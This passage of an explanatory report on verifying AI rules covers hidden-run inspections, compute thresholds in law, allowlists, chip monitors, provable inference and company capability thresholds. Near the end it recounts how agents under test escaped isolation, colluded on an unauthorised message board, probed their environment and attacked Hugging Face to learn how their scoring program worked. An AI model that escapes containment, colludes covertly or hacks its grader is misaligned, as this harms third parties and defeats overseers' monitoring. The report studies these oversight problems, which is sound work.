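If the hidden run produced 1% of the snapshots and the inspector checks 300, the chance of missing it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector catches it about 95% of the time. The odds are the same whether the 300 come from a collection of a hundred thousand or a hundred million, because they depend on the fraction of snapshots the run produced. If that fraction were only 0.1%, checking 300 would catch the run 26% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

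Shavit's own calculation samples chips instead of snapshots. A chip gives the run away only if it took part and also saved a snapshot while doing so. If each chip saves one every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, which is again about 95%. He then works out how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run, assuming that all the chips are H100s:

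| Size of the hidden run | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, a model of 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they occupy so many chips. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine a thousand chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer would lower the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors would have more rounds in which to find the chips.

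The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Before a run passes the limit, its snapshots look like those of a permitted run, so it has to continue well past the limit before inspectors can be sure of finding a violation. To be sure of catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a government would have to set the limit in the calculation at half that.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The inspectors must choose at random from all the relevant chips, including any that the developer would prefer to hide. The developer must be unable to delete or replace snapshots without leaving traces, and refusing to hand them over must count against the developer. Inspectors must also be able to recognise a snapshot from a forbidden run, which again raises the unsolved problem of false transcripts.

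How much that last assumption matters depends on how the check fails. If it misses half of all false transcripts at random, the effective fraction in the first example drops from 1% to 0.5%, and checking 300 snapshots still catches the run 78% of the time. Checking more snapshots can make up for these random misses. But if the developer has found a method of forgery that fools the check every time, the inspector could examine every snapshot and find nothing.

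### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments already use training computation as a legal trigger. The main reason, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is that a threshold is an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious, large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

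California's threshold is ten times higher: its law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that developers above the threshold with annual revenues of more than $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they govern their AI. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex.

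New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The text published by the New York State Senate also counts computation done after the original training run. The same law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Companies that only use or host other people's models are exempt. Lawmakers softened the Act in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the extra duties for large developers now depend on the same $500 million in revenue as in California, and that the maximum fines were cut to a tenth of their previous level, with up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3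 million for a later one.

In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

None of these measures forbids a training run of any size. A company that passes 10²⁶ operations in California must publish documents but can then continue. The laws also rely on developers to count their own operations, so they provide little evidence about whether a government could detect a run that a developer wanted to hide. They do show that lawmakers can write a definition in FLOP and that companies can work out whether it applies to them. No one has yet written such a workable definition of "dangerous". California's legislators did not think the FLOP definition would always be enough. The text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a collection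 of AI laws, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

### A run divided among several providers

A developer could try to stay under a threshold by renting chips from several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the run. Criminals do something similar when they split a large sum into bank deposits too small for the bank to report. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect such divided runs by pooling their records.

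Seferis and Fist build on *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that the companies that rent out chips keep records for regulators and help to verify what their customers do. Seferis and Fist first sort each customer's workloads by three quantities that these companies can measure: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed at which the machines exchange data. A workload that exceeds the limit for any one of them counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be much lower than the legal threshold, because a customer may split a training run into small parts. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

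The second step is to add up the suspicious workloads from the same customer. If they follow one another, they could be successive stages of one run. If they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, they could be parts of one run spread across several places. When the combined total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an inspector investigates further.

The limit on speed catches developers who are willing to train slowly. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a leading model within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more will be out of date before it is ready. They would set the limit low enough that training under it would take three to four years. A run of 10²⁶ operations spread over three years needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. That would take about a thousand H100s running at their theoretical maximum, or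 about two thousand at the rate in the European Commission's example. Any customer keeping that many chips busy would attract attention, regardless of what the chips were used for.

Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they think few companies can afford such large workloads, so checking some of them unnecessarily would not cost much. The crude limits, which test only whether the totals are large enough, are also harder to evade than a search for a characteristic pattern. A developer can disguise a training run by adding other activity, but can't remove the operations and data traffic that the training needs. However, the limits can't distinguish a training run from a big weather simulation.

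The conclusion holds only if fewer than about ten cloud companies can host a leading training run, and if those companies record the three quantities for each workload and know who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government require them to check their customers, much as banks do. The companies must also report large workloads to one another or to a central body, because otherwise nobody can add up the parts of a training run split between them. Seferis and Fist say that this reporting is only partly in place, and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to cooperate. Their plan would also do little about a developer that owns its data centre, because no outside provider could report it.

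Seferis and Fist reason through the possible cases but do not test their method on records from real cloud companies. Their judgement that it is "likely feasible" is therefore about a system that nobody has built. They say the method would fail if a leading model could be trained in separate places with almost no exchange of data. Experiments with four groups of eight chips have already cut this traffic about 500-fold for models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist doubt that results from so few chips will carry over to a leading run, and they expect that even after a thousandfold cut, such a run would still produce plenty of detectable traffic at regular intervals.

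If they do carry over, inspectors may have to rely more on people than on network records. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers runs spread over many small sites. Such a run could require tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. But in MIRI's scenario, governments have already located most AI chips and begun to track them, so few remain to hide.

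## The case for running only approved software

A limit on the size of training runs doesn't cover runs below the limit or copies of finished models. Supporters of an allowlist would instead have computers run only approved software, whatever its size.

### Reversing the default

Russell ended his 2023 testimony by proposing to replace present computers, which run anything not known to be malicious, with machines that "run nothing unless it's known to be safe". Unlike present computers, these machines would not run a program that nobody has seen before.

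Russell had in mind people who might deliberately release a capable but unsafe AI system. Rules for companies would not stop them, but governments could require the few firms that make advanced chips to build the check into the hardware.

Russell admits that switching to machines that run only approved software would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users. Software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions of their products that work only on the new machines. His lecture slides *Safe AI* describe the result as an ecosystem in which hardware requires certified software and software requires hardware that checks certificates. Without the second requirement, people could keep using their old computers.

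"Known to be safe" could mean that a computer has checked who signed a program, that an inspector has checked that a chip's work matches what its operator declared, or that a program comes with a proof that it has a certain property. Each gives more assurance than the one before, and only a proof deals with what the program will do.

### Checking who signed a program

Russell would start with signatures. A producer signs a program by using a secret key to turn the program's hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. Before starting a program, the computer would compute the hash again, check the signature and look up the signer on a list.

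Checking a program's digital signature before running it takes little computation and is a familiar technique. Russell mentions that many web browsers already make such checks, and secure boot does the same for firmware. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for the program and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't show that the program is harmless, or even that the right person used the key. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Windows accepted them because the signatures were valid.

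Someone must also have the authority to sign software. Russell worries that licensing authorities could be cumbersome and restrictive, so he regards signatures as only a first step.

### Accounting for every chip

A signature check happens before a program starts, but an inspector at a data centre also wants to know what the chips did afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method for this called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors confirm that the register is correct, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

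Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours at the rate in the European Commission's example. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 90% of the time, the remaining 720,000 chip-hours are enough for only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the operator cannot have completed such a run that month. After eight months, however, the unexplained hours add up to enough. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of unexplained hours, and combine the totals of data centres that could have worked on the same run.

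The operator might also exaggerate how long its permitted work took. Inspectors can check this by repeating a sample of the work and measuring how much computation it needs. Shavit proposed this for training, and it also works for inference. Inspectors run the same model on a recorded prompt with the same settings and compare the output with the recorded reply. As in Shavit's design, this requires computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

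Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a way to verify AI computing without chips that both sides trust. Taps on the network record the data going in and out of the operator's machines. The operator keeps the records and the inspector receives only their hashes, which would no longer match if the operator altered the records. Later the inspector picks a random sample, and the operator has to submit the original records to a disconnected set of computers, which repeat the work and report only facts that both sides agreed to disclose. To guard against sabotaged equipment, several devices from different makers repeat the important calculations, and the two sides compare the results.

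Cankaya argues that a state trying to cheat secretly is much easier to guard against than an open attacker, because every sample could expose it. But inspectors can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit. Cankaya wants both sides to settle beforehand how they will investigate mismatches, because states could cheat safely if inspectors excused every mismatch as a fault, while treating every fault as a violation would soon end the agreement. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

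### Comparing a chip's current with the declared work

Repeating a workload requires the operator's weights and data, even if the inspector never sees them. Kimpson's anomaly detector needs neither, because it compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of its declared work.

He recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and summarised the pattern of the current in each window with 25 numbers. His program learned these numbers from some recordings of declared work, and he used others to set how unusual a window had to be for the program to flag it. The program raised an alarm only when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

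Although it was given no examples of training, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false alarm figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarm while the chip was generating text, but that period was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. The disguises were also fixed in advance, whereas a real operator could adapt them to the monitor.

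An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the GPU ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and it scored this work about as high as training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The check also depends on a good recording. In one exploratory test, a program fitted to a few minutes from a single day flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. If the recording omits a declared kind of work, the monitor usually raises so many alarms that inspectors notice. A contaminated recording is more dangerous because the monitor can then miss forbidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor on work they know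 to be forbidden. A data centre that serves many models would need a recording of each, and he did not test the method in that setting.

An allowlist makes this kind of monitoring easier. Kimpson notes that unusual behaviour is hard to detect where almost anything is permitted. If an agreement requires operators to declare all their work, any undeclared work counts as an anomaly, and inspectors do not have to guess what a violation would look like.

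### Proving which model gave a reply

Kimpson's monitor learned from one small model and cannot establish exactly which weights a chip is using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype, FlashProve, that can link a reply to a particular set of weights. Chatbot users normally have to trust the company about which model answered them. A service that passes requests on to several models could secretly choose a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the text in transit.

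With FlashProve, the company first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it then computes a proof that those weights produce that reply from the given prompt. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that is quick to check and does not reveal the secret data behind it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), anyone who has the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the reply came from different weights, the check fails.

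The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements. Preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes, and it then works for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. One H100 can produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds, whereas an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours on the same model, as Infobae reports.

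Producing the proofs still takes far more GPU time than producing the replies. To process the same text, FlashProve used about 72 times as much as vLLM, a common program for running models, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Few companies would use that much GPU time on every reply, but inspectors could demand proofs for a random sample. If a company had to prove one reply in a thousand, its GPU time would rise by about 7 to 9%. This is just below 10%, which Cankaya considers the most that companies and governments are likely to accept for monitoring, though Cankaya would prefer less than 1%.

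The prototype is not ready for a commercial chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and most real conversations are much longer. It also proves what a special version of the model would output, one that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the highest-rated token. Companies normally run models with decimal numbers and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary decimal arithmetic matched the whole-number version at every position. A mismatch would therefore not show that a company had swapped the model. The researchers also offer a more tolerant check, but it gives weaker assurance.

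Both methods can establish what was run, but not whether it was safe. Kimpson's monitor can show that a chip is doing its declared work, and FlashProve can show that a particular model wrote a reply. FlashProve's proofs would be just as valid if that model were dangerous, and running a dangerous model that inspectors had recorded as declared work would not trigger the monitor's alarm.

Knowing which model is running is still worthwhile, because a safety test is of little use if the company can then offer the public a different model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verification, says that proving which version of a model is running seems feasible and commercially useful. This proof would let an auditor check whether the model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply, but it can't improve the evaluation itself.

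### Programs that carry their own proof

Russell's preferred solution is for each program to come with a proof that it is safe, which the hardware checks before running it. This would not require a licensing authority, since a valid proof is equally good whether a large company or an unknown student wrote the program. The computer scientist George Necula described this technique, called proof-carrying code, in a 1997 paper, but Russell notes that it has not been widely adopted.

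With proof-carrying code, the computer's owner sets a policy, an exact rule that every program must follow. The programmer supplies a proof that the program follows it. A small program called a checker confirms every step of the proof before the computer runs the programmer's program.

A common policy is memory safety, which means that a program uses only the parts of the memory that belong to it. Attackers often break into computers by getting a program to read or write somewhere else. Suppose a program may read only memory slots 100 to 109, which hold ten numbers, and its job is to add them up. It uses a counter, i:

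start with i = 0; while i < 10, read slot 100 + i and add 1 to i

The checker works out from the code what the programmer has to prove, namely that every slot the program reads is between 100 and 109. The proof might go as follows. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The program reads a slot only after confirming that i is less than 10, and since i is a whole number, it is then at most 9. Therefore:

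0 ≤ i ≤ 9, so 100 ≤ 100 + i ≤ 109

The checker only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule of logic. If someone changes the 10 in the program to 11, so that it also reads slot 110, the old proof no longer fits and the computer won't run the program. To write a new proof, the programmer would have to prove something false.

The owner therefore has to trust only the policy, the checker and the hardware they run on, not the programmer. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the computer rejects any program without a proof.

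However, a proof covers only the properties in the policy. The program in the example is memory-safe regardless of what the ten numbers are or how someone uses the total. Similarly, a program that multiplies a model's weights could be memory-safe and still run a dangerous model.

People who write exact policies can still fail to write what they meant. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove the security properties of its method. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code describe the same system. Someone has to read the formal statements to check that they match. The fast checker for everyday use is written in another language and has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof.

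### Extending proofs to AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proofs are the only way to guarantee control over AI systems that surpass people. No system, however intelligent, can find a valid proof of a false statement. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and use a simple checker to catch any mistake or trick.

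It is hard to prove much about a large neural network directly, so Tegmark and Omohundro hope AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about. Their plan also includes hardware that runs only programs that have the required proof. Researchers have not yet translated anything like a leading language model in this way.

Better tools might solve that problem, but someone would still have to write the policy. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a safety guarantee requires a way to check proofs, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a mathematical model of the world that predicts the effects of the system's actions. For memory safety, the model only has to cover the computer, which engineers designed and can describe completely. A proof that an AI system will not harm people would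 need a model of people.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has such a model or is likely to have one soon. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the real world is only as good as the rules and measurements that connect the two. For example, the makers of a DNA synthesis machine could prove that it never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens. To prove that it never makes anything that causes disease, they would need exact rules for how every possible sequence affects the human body. The list can be exact only because it is a denylist, and it leaves out pathogens nobody has described yet.

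One response is to prove narrower properties. Russell proposes basic requirements for AI systems, for example that they must not copy themselves or break into other computers. These are much easier to state formally than "do no harm", though defining a break-in is not trivial. Russell calls such requirements necessary but not sufficient. A chatbot could persuade someone to poison a reservoir without copying itself or breaking into another computer.

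Proofs may be more useful for protecting the monitor than for judging the model. The code that checks signatures or records hashes is small, its job is easy to define, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could defeat the whole system.

### Programs that run other programs

An allowlist also has to deal with interpreters, which are programs that read instructions from a file and carry them out. Every web browser contains one to run the code in web pages, and most AI researchers write in Python, which normally runs through an interpreter. The hardware treats the interpreter as the program and the file as data, so approving an interpreter does not mean approving the files people give it.

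A model server, such as vLLM, has the same problem. It loads weights from a file and uses them to answer requests, so its code is the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous. A computer that checked only the code would run either model, so approval has to cover the weights too.

The hardware can't easily block unapproved weights by itself, because weights look like any other numbers. The approved server would have to hash each weights file and refuse any whose hash was not on the list. Every other approved interpreter would need a similar check on whatever it runs, because an interpreter without one would run anything it was given. FlashProve avoids part of this problem because its proof covers the weights used to produce a reply and doesn't require trusting the server.

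Even a harmless-looking program can be an interpreter. The programmer Ishan Anand rebuilt a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using ordinary formulas in an Excel spreadsheet. Excel runs it very slowly, and a leading model would be useless at that speed. Regulators could reasonably ignore interpreters on slow computers and require approved weights only on computers with fast chips. They would then again need a limit on computing power, which an allowlist seemed to make unnecessary.

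Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, so even a small update would need a new approval unless a rule exempted updates too small to matter. A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it, which may give it instructions, a memory and the ability to use other programs. Cankaya would have regulators approve this software too. But people can still misuse an approved model in approved software, and Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. The draft addresses it with a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, so even a system based on an allowlist needs a denylist as well.

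Before a training run, a regulator can examine the code, the data and the planned size of the run, but the trained weights do not exist yet, so it has to let training begin before anyone can test them. Cankaya would require developers to report their systems during and after training, and to give an independent body a hash of every saved version of the weights. This creates a record of where each model came from, but not a way to decide which runs to permit.

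### Who decides what to approve

Someone therefore has to decide whether to approve each model. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule allowing states to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluators have judged the risks to international security to be manageable. Inspectors can verify that the deployed model is the one the evaluators examined, but whether its risks are manageable is a matter of judgement. As one criterion, Cankaya suggests a standard set of tests that regulators would update as the science improves. The people who design those tests need some description of what makes a model dangerous, and approval schemes lack one just as denylists do.

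Supporters of an allowlist can reply that it blocks unfamiliar systems by default. Examiners who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous can refuse to approve it, so the burden of their uncertainty falls on the developer. Russell points out that governments already treat aircraft, medicines and nuclear power this way. The provider has to show that its product meets the safety criteria, even if that turns out to be impossible.

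Medicines are an encouraging example because regulators ask for evidence about each drug and do not need a description of every possible poison. But drug trials can start with a small number of volunteers, which limits the harm to them if the drug goes wrong. The trial itself could be dangerous for an AI system that might escape human control.

The reply also assumes that examiners will refuse when they are in doubt. A company that has spent billions on a model will press them to approve it, and so may its government if a rival country is ahead. If the examiners give in and approve every model in which their tests find nothing wrong, they are applying a denylist to one model at a time, because any model passes unless it shows a danger they already know about.

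To keep the advantage of blocking software by default, examiners would have to require positive evidence that a model is safe. Nobody currently knows how to provide this for the most capable models, so a strict allowlist would stop companies from releasing them. People who want a ban would see that as the purpose of the rule. Russell expects even his basic requirements to push developers to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable, and a strict allowlist would give them a much stronger reason to do it.

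## The case for learning the description from successive models

Examiners who approve or refuse models need some idea of what makes a model dangerous. The companies that build the most capable models try to develop one by writing down what a dangerous model would be able to do, testing each new model for those abilities, and revising the description based on what they find.

This approach assumes that dangerous abilities develop gradually. A model that can break into well-protected computers without help will presumably come after models that need help or can only break into poorly protected ones. If so, testers can learn from the weaker models what to look for in the stronger ones. The third premise of the circularity argument would then be false, because testers could describe a fully dangerous system without having studied one.

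OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety frameworks based on this idea. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. Anthropic describes its commitments as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. Some policy researchers want governments to plan in the same way. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss specifying in advance the point at which AI systems that do AI research would pose severe risks. If a system passed that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research.

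### How a company writes a capability threshold

A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before stricter rules apply to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) derives each threshold from a threat model, an account of how AI could cause severe harm. Severe harm here means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

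OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to causing harm, and tests must be able to measure something closely related to that harm. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. In April 2025, three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

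The requirement that tests can measure the capability excludes some of the dangers that worry supporters of a ban most. OpenAI left out a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down because it considered the threat model too immature, and listed the ability for further research instead. OpenAI's descriptions are therefore most exact for dangers that resemble known ones.

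Each of the three areas has two levels. A model at the High level makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development.

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on a model's size or design, so both can apply to models that nobody has built yet.

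Some thresholds are less useful as warnings. One sign of the Critical level in AI research is that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the faster pace must last for months before anyone could confirm it. The other sign, an AI agent that does research better than human scientists, could come earlier.

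### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI uses two kinds of test to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Automated tests measure proxies for the capability, and staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. Slower investigations, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, then check whether the scores are a reliable sign of the capability. To try to bring out the model's full capability, the testers use its strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests.

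The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers them with all the other evidence. After a high score, the committee can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more investigation. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top management can accept or reject. The final decision is a judgement made by people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

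### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI wrote its definition of a Critical cyber capability more than sixteen months before it placed the first model at that level. The company first published its framework in December 2023, and the version with the wording above dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at that level.

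OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Astra did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

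This is good evidence, at least for cyberattacks, that people can describe a dangerous system without studying one first. People described a dangerous ability, a later model had it, and OpenAI delayed parts of that model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. The earlier stages also gave some warning, since OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it placed Astra at Critical.

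The decision still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number, and the published evidence concerns a few pieces of software. OpenAI could describe these abilities in advance because human hackers already have them. Security experts know what a zero-day exploit is and what damage it can do, but they would find it much harder to describe an ability that no person has.

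OpenAI could not test Astra until it existed in some form. Testing then was early enough to add safeguards before release, but it would have been too late for a ban meant to keep anyone from building such a model.

### Two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic sets a lower level, CB-1, for models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher level, CB-2, for models that help them invent new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

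Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and deployed it with the same protections. But the line between the levels has become harder to draw. In the system card published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

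Two weeks before that decision, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support, while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic regards this as a clarification that matches the danger better. That may be true, and a description that people learn from successive models has to change as they learn. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has improved a definition or changed it so that its next product won't meet it.

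The tests also need constant work. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 was still below CB-2, points out that the decision relied heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. The latest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of appeared in May 2026, with an earlier model.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI that does AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. The company therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work or Anthropic's.

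### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing a group of its models, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were running as agents, carrying out long series of actions with software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access.

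Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

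The impossible tasks were an accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolation to contain the models. Security software monitored the network for suspicious activity. The company also monitored models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down while working, but it had focused this monitoring on employees' use of models for coding rather than on research tests.

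Several people and alarms picked up parts of what was happening, as OpenAI's technical report describes:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alarm about network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
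| 5 July | An alarm after an internal service failed | Staff took the service offline and fixed known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | An investigation connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, so it noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

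OpenAI recognised some of the signs only when it went back through its records. It used monitors to review the models' reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. As that run went on, the model had increasingly probed the computers around it, and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common. OpenAI says it had improved these monitors with "the hindsight of our investigation", so the review does not show that OpenAI could have caught the behaviour at the time.

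OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had already warned that models able to get around isolation or monitoring could undermine its efforts to track every other risk. But nobody had used this warning to build an alarm that would recognise agents leaving notes for each other. The thresholds also describe what one model can do, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that none could have alone. Testing each agent separately could have missed this.

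It is also unclear whether the thresholds kept up with the models. OpenAI says the incident showed that agents can successfully attack well-protected systems without continuous human direction. That ability is close to the second condition for a Critical cyber capability, but OpenAI placed no model at that level until Astra, about seven weeks after the attack.

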